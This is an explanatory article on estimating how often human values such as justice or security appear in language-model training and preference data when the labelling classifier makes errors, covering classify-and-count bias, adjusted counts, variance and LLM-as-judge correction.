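# Estimating how often values appear in training data when the classifier makes mistakes

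## What is counted, and what a classifier adds

Developers train a language model on text in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large corpus, much of it web pages. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of example questions and answers. Many developers then add a preference dataset, in which each entry holds a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. Researchers who audit this material often want to know which human values it carries. The basic measure is the share of texts that express a given value, such as justice or security.

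That true share is the value's prevalence, written π below. Auditors rarely know it, because nobody can read millions of texts. Instead, they label a few thousand by hand (the annotated sample), train or prompt a classifier to reproduce those labels, and run it over the dataset they care about (the audited corpus). The classifier makes mistakes, which don't reliably cancel out. *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (Forman, 2008) gives the example of tracking influenza incidents month by month, where an imperfect classifier can substantially bias the estimated prevalence.

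### The unit of counting

An auditor first has to decide what counts as one text. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) count sentences. Their corpus of news articles and party manifestos has 74,231 sentences in 2,648 documents, or about 28 per document. Suppose 2% of sentences appeal to some value. If those sentences are spread at random, about 43% of documents contain at least one. If they are concentrated in a few documents, the share could be as low as 2%. The sentence-level and document-level shares of the same corpus can therefore differ twentyfold even if every label is correct.

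An audit of conversations has to decide whether to count values in the user's words, the assistant's, or both. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an audit of preference and instruction data, treats the question and answer as one text, so a value can come from the user's words. In one exchange it labels as justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant only asks whether the user is sure. An auditor who looked only at the answer might find no value there.

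In preference data, an auditor can also count the chosen and rejected answers separately, as Obi and colleagues do for one dataset. The difference between a value's share of the chosen answers and its share of the rejected answers then matters more than either share alone. This is because preference training pushes a model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, so a value that is equally common in both has little effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found only minor differences in stance between most chosen and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

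The unit counted can also be the pair of answers. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a language model reads each pair from six preference datasets and estimates, for each of 66 values, the probability that a judge who held that value would prefer answer A, answer B or neither. A share computed from these labels shows which values the recorded preferences agree with, but not which values the answers express or why the annotators chose as they did. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) sorted the reasons users gave for their preferences and found that only 11.4% of the feedback explicitly mentioned value alignment. Helpfulness, factuality and style could outweigh value alignment even when the two answers expressed quite different values.

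The denominator needs as much care as the unit. Bhatia and colleagues also estimated stances in two fine-tuning sets, and reported 72.3% neutral items in WildChat and 67% supportive items in Alpaca. Those are shares of only the items that resembled one of their 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. If such items made up a hypothetical 2% of Alpaca, supportive items on those topics would be about 1.3% of the whole dataset.

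### Two schemes of values

Many studies of values in text use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Its refined version arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 experts to mark passages that express these values in news and manifestos in nine languages. Their labels were later used as the data for ValueEval'24, a competition in value detection. A sentence can express several values. In Yeste and Rosso's example, a sentence saying that an apprenticeship should not rule out university appeals to both Achievement and Self-direction: action. Each value is therefore labeled yes or no separately and has its own prevalence, so the 19 shares need not add up to 100%.

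In practice the experts looked for the dominant value in each sentence, so the labels undercount secondary values by design. About half the sentences express no value, and sentences average 0.58 value mentions. A value present in 5.8% of sentences therefore accounts for 10% of all mentions, so an audit has to state which percentage it reports.

Obi and colleagues drew on the literature on ethics to build a different scheme with seven categories: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice with human and animal rights. Every text gets exactly one label, so the shares sum to 100%. A dataset with many factual questions must therefore have smaller shares in the other categories, even if all its answers are fair.

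The two schemes name and group values differently. Obi and colleagues put security under well-being and peace, along with pleasure and physical fitness, while Schwartz's list has separate values for personal and societal security. Fairness and equality fall under justice in the seven-category scheme, and the nearest match among Schwartz's 19 values is Universalism: concern.

In either scheme, the "true" share is the share that trained annotators would find by following that scheme's guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well annotators agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The *ValuesML* experts reached 0.486 before curators settled their disagreements, and Obi and colleagues reported 0.85 on 200 texts that all five of their annotators labelled. The guidelines also define what counts as expressing a value. The *ValuesML* experts marked a value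 whether a text presented it as fulfilled or as under threat, so a report of a terrorist attack can count as expressing security.

### Labelling a random sample by hand

The plainest way to estimate prevalence needs no classifier. An auditor draws n texts at random from the audited corpus, labels them, and reports the share p that carry the value, with its standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

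With n = 1,000, if 300 texts carry the value, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 27% to 33%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If only 10 texts carry the value, the estimate is 1% and the standard error falls to 0.3 points, but that is nearly a third of the estimate. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so its upper end is more than three times its lower end.

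Differences between datasets are harder to estimate. If a value has a prevalence of 1% in one dataset and 1.5% in another, and the auditor labels 1,000 texts from each, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points, as large as the difference. To estimate a 1% prevalence with a standard error of a tenth of that prevalence, the auditor needs about 9,900 labelled texts, compared with about 230 for the same relative precision at 30%. For the 1% value, six datasets would take almost 60,000 labelled texts. Obi and colleagues labelled 6,501 texts with a team of five, and the *ValuesML* campaign took nearly a year. Auditors turn to classifiers because they need to measure rare values and cover many datasets.

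The formula also assumes that the n texts are independent draws. Yeste and Rosso point out that sentences from one document tend to express the same values, so they compute uncertainty by resampling whole documents. If each document has 28 sentences and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7, and 1,000 sentences from such documents carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

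A large annotated sample doesn't help either if someone chose its texts for their content. The *ValuesML* team picked news articles that looked value-laden, because values are sparse in ordinary text and expert time is expensive. That was sensible for training classifiers, but it means the share of text expressing each value in the corpus doesn't represent ordinary news, and the team doesn't claim that it does.

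When the random sample comes from the audited corpus, its estimates are right on average whatever the corpus looks like, and they are hard for a classifier to improve on. Yeste and Rosso found that hand-labelled shares from one random part of their corpus differed from the shares in another part by an average of only 0.27 percentage points per value, nearly as accurate as their best classifier-based estimates. They conclude that a classifier is most useful for texts with no annotated sample of their own.

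### Measuring a classifier's errors

Most classifiers give each text a probability that it carries the value. A threshold turns the probability into a label: with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every text at or above 0.5 as having the value. A lower threshold finds more of the texts that carry it and also produces more false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks a classifier's labels against human labels on 1,000 texts, with these invented results:

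| | Value present | Value absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels it present | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Classifier labels it absent | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prevalence π is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate (tpr), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of texts with the value that the classifier labels as having it, here 60/100 = 0.60. The false positive rate (fpr) is the share of texts without the value that the classifier labels as having it, here 90/900 = 0.10. Specificity is one minus the fpr. Youden's J is the tpr minus the fpr, here 0.50. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose tpr and fpr are equal.

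Precision runs in the other direction. It is the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct, 60/150 = 0.40. Benchmarks usually rank classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × tpr / (precision + tpr)

For the table above, this is 0.48. With many values, macro-F1 averages their F1 scores, so rare values weigh as much as common ones.

Precision depends on prevalence even if the classifier behaves in exactly the same way on every kind of text. The correct positive labels make up tpr × π of the corpus, and the false ones fpr × (1 − π), so

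precision = tpr × π / ( tpr × π + fpr × (1 − π) )

With a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10, precision is 72% when the value has a prevalence of 30%. It falls to 40% at a prevalence of 10%, and to under 6% at 1%, where false positives from the many texts without the value far outnumber the true positives. F1 falls from 0.65 at 30% prevalence to 0.10 at 1%. An auditor who measured a precision of 40% on the annotated sample therefore cannot assume the same precision for a corpus where the value is rarer.

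The tpr and fpr are different because each is calculated from a single column of the table. Adding more texts without the value increases the counts in the right-hand column, but if the new texts resemble the old ones, the classifier still mislabels a tenth of them. The rates do change when the kind of text within a column changes. For example, a classifier that recognises appeals to a fair trial but misses appeals to equal pay will have a lower tpr in a corpus full of labour disputes.

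Some methods use the probabilities directly, without a threshold, so their accuracy depends on the classifier's calibration. A classifier is calibrated if about 30% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.3 carry the value, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration depends on the dataset, so a classifier that is calibrated on the annotated sample may not be calibrated on the audited corpus.

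### Two ways in which datasets differ

Let x be a text and y be whether it carries the value. Under prior probability shift, also called label shift, the prevalence p(y) differs between datasets, but the distribution of texts with a given label, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a developer might have a model write 1,000 answers that appeal to fairness and 9,000 that do not, then use the same model and instructions to generate a second dataset with 4,000 that do and 6,000 that do not. Prevalence rises from 10% to 40%, but the classifier's tpr and fpr stay the same because the answers within each group are of the same kind in both datasets.

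Under covariate shift, the mix of texts p(x) differs between the two datasets, but the probability that a given text has the value, p(y | x), is the same in both. For example, 5% of the conversations in one collection might be about disputes at work, compared with 20% in another. If fairness comes up in 40% of such conversations and in 2% of all others, its prevalence is 3.9% in the first collection and 9.6% in the second. The texts that express fairness also differ, since disputes at work supply about half of them in the first collection and more than four fifths in the second.

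Real datasets can mix the two kinds of shift, or fit neither definition if annotators apply different standards. Correction methods assume one kind or the other, so the choice between them matters. In *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, Card and Smith (2018) argue that nearly all earlier methods share an assumption that fails for many problems, particularly those with human annotations.

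Researchers use the term "quantification" for estimating prevalence in unlabelled data. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) traces work on it under half a dozen other names, including class prior estimation and prevalence estimation. Quantification has different methods and error measures from classification, and Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021) set up the first shared task on it in *LeQua@CLEF2022*.

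## Why counting a classifier's labels gives the wrong share

The most obvious way to estimate prevalence, called classify and count (CC), is to run the classifier over the whole audited corpus and report the share of texts it labels as having the value. This gives the right share only if there are as many false positives as false negatives, and the balance between them depends on the prevalence itself.

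### The expected count

The count adds the correct positive labels to the false ones, so on average it is

expected count = π × tpr + (1 − π) × fpr

Subtracting π leaves the bias, which is the share of false positives minus the share of misses:

bias = (1 − π) × fpr − π × (1 − tpr)

As prevalence rises, fewer texts can produce false positives and more can produce misses, so the bias falls steadily. It is zero at a single prevalence:

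π* = fpr / (1 − tpr + fpr)

The bias is (1 − J) × (π* − π), where J is Youden's J. The count is too high when the value's true share, π, is below π* and too low when it is above. González and colleagues call this Forman's theorem, after George Forman, who proved it in 2008.

Take a classifier with a tpr of 0.80 and an fpr of 0.05. Its J is 0.75, and π* is 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

| True prevalence | Share counted | Error (points) | Accuracy | F1 |
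|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | +4.75 | 95% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 12.5% | +2.5 | 94% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 92% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 27.5% | −2.5 | 91% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 | 88% | 0.86 |

When 30% of texts carry the value, true positives make up 24% of the corpus and false positives 3.5%, so the measured share is 27.5%. When only 1% carry it, true positives make up 0.8% and false positives 4.95%, so the measured share is 5.75%, nearly six times the true share. Even if no text carried the value, the measured share would be 5%.

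For rare values, almost all the error comes from false positives. At a true share of 1%, raising the tpr to 0.90 would make the estimate slightly worse (5.85%), while halving the fpr would lower it to about 3.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of language models as labellers, shows that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a tpr of 0.90 and an fpr of only 0.1% overstates the prevalence by 90%, and about half of its detections are false. The same problem affects audits of models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, corrects its counts because a high fpr would make the models look more authoritarian than they are.

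### Why more text and better scores don't help

A larger corpus reduces only the random part of the error. Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, give the variance of the count for n texts as

variance = [ π × tpr × (1 − tpr) + (1 − π) × fpr × (1 − fpr) ] / n

At a true prevalence of 1%, the share of texts the classifier above labels positive has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points with 10,000 texts and 0.02 points with a million. The larger corpus narrows the 95% interval from about 5.3–6.2% to 5.7–5.8%, which still excludes the true value of 1%.

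Kloos and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that correctly labels 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it finds 98 and wrongly adds 27, and so counts 125. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, it counts 1,250. Both counts are 25% too high, although the classifier is right about 97% of the time.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can give different counts, because accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and misses, while the bias in the count depends on their difference. González and colleagues plot seven hypothetical classifiers, all 90% accurate, whose counts can be off by up to 24 points. One has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.14, and another has rates of 0.76 and 0.04. In a corpus where 30% of texts carry the value, both are right about 90% of the time,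 but the first labels 40% of the texts as carrying it and the second labels 26%.

F1 is no better a guide to the count's error. In the table above, F1 is highest at a prevalence of 50%, where the count is furthest from the true share.

### Forman's demonstration

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, showed the effect on real text. He trained a classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. Its F1 was nearly 90% in cross-validation, which holds back each part of the training data in turn for testing. He then varied the share of positives in the test set. As the formula predicts, the count was too high when positives were rarer than in the balanced training set and too low when they were more common. For instance, a classifier with a tpr of 0.90 and an fpr of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data, but it labels 14% of examples positive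 when the true share is 5%.

Forman then tested 21 text classification tasks with training sets of different sizes and mixes. With the true share of positives fixed at 20%, more training data did not make the plain count converge on 20%. Adding negative examples pushed the count further below 20%, because an algorithm that minimises its errors on mostly negative data learns to favour the negative label. Matching the training mix to the test mix did not help either. The plain count was most accurate when about 30% of the training examples were positive.

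Forman also rejected setting the threshold during training so that false positives and misses balance, because the right balance depends on the prevalence in the new data, which is unknown. He recommended plain counting only with an extremely accurate classifier, and expected it to work for tasks like telling German news articles from English ones. Values are much harder to tell apart, and even the *ValuesML* experts agreed only moderately before curation.

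Forman created his test sets by removing positives or negatives at random, so the kinds of text within each class stayed the same. His results therefore isolate the effect of prevalence.

### Differences between datasets

Auditors often care less about one dataset's prevalence than about a contrast, the difference between two datasets or groups of texts. If the tpr and fpr are the same in both, the fpr term cancels when the auditor subtracts one count from the other:

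expected difference in counts = J × (π₁ − π₂)

If a value appears in 30% of the texts in one dataset and 20% in another, counting the labels from the classifier above gives 27.5% and 20%, so a 10-point difference appears as 7.5 points. The difference shrinks because misses occur only in texts that have the value, and false positives only in texts that don't. The dataset where the value is more common therefore has more misses and fewer false positives, which pulls its count towards the other dataset's.

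Counting a classifier's labels can understate the difference between two groups of texts even when the overall share looks right. In an example from Yeste and Rosso, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Counting its labels gives shares of 11.3% and 7.7%. Their average is 9.5%, close to the true average of 10%, but the gap has fallen from 8 points to 3.6.

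Classifier errors distort ratios more than differences when a value is rare. If 3% of the chosen answers in a preference dataset and 2% of the rejected ones express a value, the classifier with a J of 0.75 labels 7.25% and 6.5% as expressing it. The value then appears to be only 12% more common in the chosen answers, when it is actually 50% more common.

If a classifier has the same error rates on two datasets, equal prevalences give equal expected counts, and a difference in prevalence keeps its direction as long as J is positive. If the error rates differ, neither is guaranteed. For example, if the value has a prevalence of 10% in both datasets but the fpr is 0.05 in one and 0.08 in the other, the counts are 12.5% and 15.2%. The auditor would then report a difference of 2.7 points that doesn't exist.

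### Several categories at once

When a classifier assigns each text to one of several categories, a confusion matrix records its error rates. The entry M(i, j) is the share of texts truly in category j that the classifier puts in category i. The expected count for category i adds up the contributions from every category:

expected count of i = M(i, 1) × π₁ + M(i, 2) × π₂ + … + M(i, k) × π_k

Here is an invented matrix for three categories similar to those of Obi and colleagues:

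| Classifier's label | Truly civility | Truly empathy | Truly justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Empathy | 25% | 75% | 5% |
| Justice | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose the true shares are 10% civility, 60% empathy and 30% justice. The classifier labels a fifth of the empathy texts, or 12% of the corpus, as civility, but the civility texts it labels as empathy make up only 2.5% of the corpus. Once errors involving justice are included, its counts are 20.5% civility, 49% empathy and 30.5% justice. Civility appears about twice as common as it is, while the share for justice is nearly right. Combining civility and empathy removes most of the error, since their combined count is 69.5% and their true share is 70%.

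Now take a second dataset with 10% civility, 30% empathy and 60% justice. Civility's true share and every entry in the matrix are unchanged, but its count falls to 16% because there are fewer empathy texts to mislabel as civility. If the auditor treated civility as a yes-or-no question, its fpr would be 15% in the first dataset and 10% in the second. The rule that contrasts shrink by a factor of J therefore fails for a single category when the mix of the other categories changes.

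Schwartz's values have separate yes-or-no labels, but neighbouring values can affect each other's counts. For example, a classifier for personal security might wrongly apply that label to 20% of texts about societal security alone, and to 2% of all other texts without personal security. If the texts about societal security alone make up 10% of those without personal security, the overall false positive rate is 3.8%, and if they make up 30%, it is 7.4%. A dataset with more content about national defence could therefore seem to contain more appeals to personal security.

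Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, compared 24 ways of estimating class shares on 40 datasets. They found much larger errors with three to five classes than with two.

### The case for plain counting

Moreo and Sebastiani (2020), in *Re-Assessing the “Classify and Count” Quantification Method*, argue that plain counting deserves a better reputation because earlier comparisons, including some of their own, used poorly tuned classifiers. Researchers had often left the classifier's settings at their defaults or chosen them to maximise classification accuracy. Moreo and Sebastiani instead chose settings that minimised a quantification loss (here, the average gap between the estimated and true shares) on validation samples whose share of positives ranged from 0% to 100%.

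They tested this on three collections of reviews, again with samples covering the full range of shares. The table shows the average error in percentage points for logistic regression, one of the two classifiers that did best overall. EM prior correction, which re-estimates the share by reweighting the classifier's probabilities, had the lowest error of the methods they compared.

| Method | Film reviews (50% positive in training) | Kindle reviews (92%) | Harry Potter reviews (98%) |
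|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count, default settings | 5.9 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Plain count, tuned | 6.2 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Adjusted count, tuned | 1.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| EM prior correction, tuned | 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Tuning greatly reduced errors on the two unbalanced collections, but not for every type of classifier. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, still had errors of 48 and 50 points on those collections. A classifier that labelled every review positive would have an average error of 50 points. Tuning did not help on the balanced film reviews.

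Moreo and Sebastiani conclude that plain counting and its variants come close to the best methods once properly tuned. This is fairly accurate for the adjusted count on film reviews, but the tuned plain count still had about two to four times the error of EM prior correction.

Their procedure also gives equal weight to every prevalence from 0% to 100%. For a given J, the average bias over that range is smallest when the count is exact at a prevalence of 50%. With a J of 0.75, such a classifier has a tpr of 0.875 and an fpr of 0.125. When the true prevalence is 1%, its count is about 13%, which is worse than the 5.75% from the classifier used earlier. To tune a classifier for counting rare values, an auditor would need validation samples in which those values are rare.

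Schumacher and colleagues also found that plain counting performs poorly. With two classes, its estimates were off from the true prevalence by an average of 26 points, compared with about 5 for the best methods. Two methods that train a classifier on a quantification loss and then count its labels were off by 21 and 29 points. These methods optimise for the class mix in the training data, whereas Moreo and Sebastiani tuned across many mixes. Errors also grew especially fast for methods that rely on counting as the class mix in the test data moved away from the training mix.

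*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) shows that, under prior probability shift, the bias from counting is at most the larger of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For every classifier, counting is also exact at one prevalence, but Tasche compares this to a broken clock that is right once a day. Counting can work in principle if the count is correct on the training data and the new data have nearly the same prevalence.

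Meeting the first condition takes care. Tasche examined the Q-measure, a training target that other researchers had proposed for classifiers meant for counting. It rewards both a high true positive rate (tpr) and a correct count on the training data. In his example, 25% of the training cases were positive. When he gave the two goals equal weight, the best classifier labelled more than 25% of its own training data positive. The count became correct only when he gave count accuracy four times the weight of the tpr.

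The bias formula also gives the error in the count when prevalence then changes. In Tasche's example, a classifier whose count is exact at 25% has a tpr of about 0.74 and an fpr of about 0.09. If the true prevalence in the new data is 20%, the count is about 22%, which is closer than the 25% an auditor would get by reusing the share from the training data. If the true prevalence is 5%, the count is about 12%. The count moves in the same direction as the true prevalence, but by only about 65% as much, which is the value of J.

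An auditor can use an annotated sample to choose a threshold that makes the count correct on that sample. The auditor can also use it to estimate the tpr and fpr, and then solve the expected-count formula for π, as the adjusted count does.

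## Adjusting the count for the classifier's error rates

The expected count can be rewritten as fpr + J × π. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J therefore gives the prevalence:

π = (count − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

This correction is called adjusted classify and count (ACC). The classifier in the last section's table had a tpr of 0.80 and an fpr of 0.05, and it labelled 5.75% of texts positive when the true share was 1%. Subtracting the fpr of 5% leaves 0.75%, and dividing that by 0.75 (the tpr minus the fpr) gives 1%. The same calculation corrects a count of 42.5% to the true 50%.

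### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on labelled texts it did not learn from, and work out its tpr and fpr.
2. Run it over the audited corpus with the same threshold, and work out the share it labels positive.
3. Subtract the fpr and divide by J.
4. If the result is below 0 or above 1, replace it with 0 or 1.

The first step requires texts that the classifier wasn't trained on, because it makes fewer mistakes on its training texts. Forman used 50-fold cross-validation for this. An auditor who prompts a language model should likewise exclude from this step any texts used to write the prompt.

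In one round of a Swiss study of schoolchildren, 94.5% tested positive for coronavirus antibodies on a test with a tpr of 94% and an fpr of 0.8%. The formula gives 100.5%, which the fourth step clips to 100%.

That study is the worked example in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (2025), a review of antibody surveys. Epidemiologists know ACC as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it for screening tests in 1978. Forman brought it to text classification in 2005, though *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* points out that others had derived it before him.

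Epidemiologists still often skip the correction. The review found that 76% of 314 surveys published in 2022 did not correct for test errors. Of the 72 that did, 41 used the Rogan-Gladen formula. Leaving out the correction often did little harm. Among the 122 uncorrected surveys that reported both error rates, 60% had an expected bias of less than one percentage point. Antibody tests are very accurate, with a median fpr of 0.4% in these surveys. A value classifier with an fpr of 5% would produce more than ten times as many false positives from the same number of negatives.

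In Forman's tests on text, the adjusted count, unlike the plain count, approached the true share as he added training data. With only 10 positive training examples, the adjusted count did poorly. With 50, when positives were rare in the test set, it was more accurate than the method he preferred, which fits the whole distribution of classifier scores. With 200, the two methods were about equally accurate. If a value appears in 1% of texts, an auditor would have to label about 20,000 random texts to find 200 positive examples.

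### Rare values and the false positive rate

ACC assumes that the tpr and fpr are the same in the audited corpus as in the annotated sample, as they are under prior probability shift. Suppose 1% of texts in the corpus carry the value, and the auditor measures an fpr of 0.05 on the sample. If the fpr in the corpus is actually 0.06, the classifier labels 6.74% of texts positive and ACC gives 2.3%, more than twice the true share. If it is 0.04, the classifier labels 4.76% positive and ACC gives −0.3%, which the auditor clips to zero. At a true prevalence of 30%, ACC gives 30.9% when the corpus fpr is 0.06 and 29.1% when it is 0.04.

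In general, the error is

error = [ π × (change in tpr) + (1 − π) × (change in fpr) ] / J

where each change is the rate in the audited corpus minus the rate the auditor used. For a rare value the first term is tiny. If the tpr fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the estimate would move only from 1% to 0.87%.

Sampling error in the fpr can be enough to keep the auditor from telling a prevalence of 1% from zero. An fpr of 0.05 measured on 1,000 texts without the value has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which becomes 0.9 points in the prevalence estimate after division by J.

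Clipping biases estimates upward, because it removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. With the fpr measured on 1,000 texts, a value that never appears in the corpus would get an average estimate of about 0.4%. An auditor who plans to average or subtract estimates should keep the unclipped figures.

### More than two categories

With several categories, the auditor solves one equation per category. The last section's confusion matrix for civility, empathy and justice produced counts of 20.5%, 49% and 30.5%. The true shares have to satisfy

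20.5% = 0.70 × civility + 0.20 × empathy + 0.05 × justice

49.0% = 0.25 × civility + 0.75 × empathy + 0.05 × justice

30.5% = 0.05 × civility + 0.05 × empathy + 0.90 × justice

The solution is 10% civility, 60% empathy and 30% justice, which are the shares that generated the counts. In matrix notation, the counts equal M × π, so π = M⁻¹ × counts.

If the classifier gives texts from two categories almost the same mix of labels, two columns of M are nearly the same and the system is ill-conditioned. This means that small errors in the counts cause large errors in the solution. In the matrix above, the classifier labels 70% of civility texts and 20% of empathy texts as civility, a gap of 0.50. If the civility count is one point too high and the empathy count one point too low, the estimate for civility is off by two points.

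Now suppose the classifier labels 50% of civility texts and 40% of empathy texts as civility, with its errors on justice unchanged. The gap between the two rates is 0.10, and the same one-point error in the counts moves the estimate for civility by ten points, from 10% to 20%. The combined share of civility and empathy doesn't change, so an auditor whose classifier can't separate two categories can still report their total.

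The matrix can also help with yes-or-no labels when neighbouring values cause false positives. In the last section's example, the fpr for personal security was 3.8% in one dataset and 7.4% in another, because the second had more texts about societal security. With a J of 0.75, using the first rate on the second dataset would overstate a rare value by nearly five percentage points. The auditor could instead divide the texts into those with personal security, those with societal security alone, and those with neither. The error rates within each category stay the same when the mix of texts changes. This is practical only for a few known confusions, since 19 yes-or-no values have more than 500,000 possible combinations.

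*A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) proposes a way for social scientists to estimate the share of documents in each category without classifying each one. The method solves the same kind of system of equations, but uses patterns of words in place of a classifier's labels. It measures how often each pattern occurs in each category of the hand-labelled texts. Each pattern's frequency in the unlabelled corpus is an average of those frequencies, weighted by the unknown shares, so the method can solve for the shares.

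Direct estimation avoids the classifier but still relies on ACC's assumption that each category's language is the same in both sets of texts. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, note that direct estimation can perform poorly when the meaning of language changes between the two sets, or when language is too similar across categories. The first problem makes the measured frequencies wrong for the new corpus, and the second makes the system of equations ill-conditioned.

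### Why the variance grows as 1/J²

Dividing by J multiplies any error in the count or the fpr by 1/J, so it multiplies the standard error by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². The variance becomes 1.8 times as large when J is 0.75, and 16 times as large when J is 0.25.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes the uncertainty in the error rates:

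standard error = √( count × (1 − count)/n + (1 − π)² × fpr × (1 − fpr)/m₀ + π² × tpr × (1 − tpr)/m₁ ) / J

Here n is the number of texts in the audited corpus, m₀ is the number of labelled texts without the value, and m₁ is the number with it. Only the first term shrinks as the corpus grows. With a million texts in the corpus, 1,000 labelled texts without the value and 100 with it, the classifier with a J of 0.75 estimates a 1% prevalence with a standard error of 0.91 percentage points, almost all of it from uncertainty in the estimated fpr.

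Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 83,000 labelled texts that lack the value. Labelling random texts from the audited corpus gives the same precision with about 9,900. One annotated sample can serve many corpora with ACC if the error rates are the same in each, but here an auditor would need at least nine corpora before ACC saved any labelling.

ACC does better with common values. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which its estimate has a lower variance than one made by labeling the same number of texts directly from the audited corpus. If the annotated sample has the same prevalence as the corpus, the classifier above meets this condition when the prevalence is between about 13% and 67%. A classifier that is equally accurate on texts with and without the value cannot meet it at any prevalence if its J is below 0.71.

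The correction can make an estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the corrected figure can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. This is clearest when the raw count happens to be right, as it is at a prevalence of 20% for the classifier above. With 100 labelled texts of each kind, ACC would then add a standard error of 2.6 points without removing any bias.

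An auditor who can choose which texts to label can reduce the variance. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set and then splitting the rest of the budget by the rule

m₀ / m₁ = (1/count − 1) × √( fpr / (1 − tpr) )

For a count of 5.75%, this rule gives about eight texts without the value for each text with it. But the rule assumes that the classifier is very accurate, and so that the count is close to the true prevalence. If the true prevalence is 1%, the full formula for the standard error gives a best ratio of about 54 texts without the value for each text with it.

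### Choosing and combining thresholds

The threshold sets both error rates, so the choice of threshold also affects the variance. Kloos and colleagues describe two common rules. MAX picks the threshold with the largest J, and T50 picks the one where the tpr is 0.50.

For rare values, a threshold with a smaller J can give a more precise estimate. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the classifier's tpr from 0.80 to 0.60 and its fpr from 0.05 to 0.01. J falls from 0.75 to 0.59, but the standard error at a prevalence of 1% also falls, from 0.91 to 0.53 percentage points, because the lower fpr reduces the error more than the smaller divisor increases it.

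Median Sweep, another of Forman's methods, uses every score that occurs in the audited corpus as a threshold, calculates ACC at each one where J is above 1/4, and takes the median of the results. The cutoff on J removes the least stable estimates, and the median limits the effect of any remaining outliers. In the comparison of 24 methods by Schumacher and colleagues, Median Sweep was the best of those that correct a count.

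Kloos and colleagues made Continuous Sweep by changing Median Sweep in three ways. They fit a smooth curve to each class's scores instead of using the raw steps in the data. They average the ACC estimates over a continuous range of thresholds instead of taking the median. They also derive the variance of the result, so they can choose the cutoff for J that minimises it.

They compared the methods on 5,000 test sets from the LeQua2022 competition, each with 250 product reviews, and true shares ranging from 0% to 100%. The best cutoff for J was 0.40. Median Sweep was off by an average of 2.9 percentage points and Continuous Sweep by 2.6. EM prior correction was slightly better, at 2.3, and its lead over Continuous Sweep was largest when the true share was near 0% or 100%.

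Continuous Sweep depends on fitting the right kind of curve. When Kloos and colleagues fitted a symmetrical normal curve to strongly skewed scores in simulations, Continuous Sweep did worse than Median Sweep. None of their simulations had a prevalence below 30%, so they provide little evidence about rare values. Combining thresholds also can't correct for a change in the classifier's behaviour between datasets, because every estimate relies on error rates from the same annotated sample.

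### Language models as judges

The formula has recently come back into use for evaluating AI systems. Developers often use one language model to judge whether another model's answers are correct, then report the share judged correct. This is classify and count, where the prevalence being estimated is the evaluated model's true accuracy.

Lee and colleagues first simulated a judge with a tpr of 0.90 and an fpr of 0.30, using 1,000 answers to score and 200 with human labels. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The 95% intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the raw share was close to the true accuracy. The intervals around the corrected share contained it about 95% of the time.

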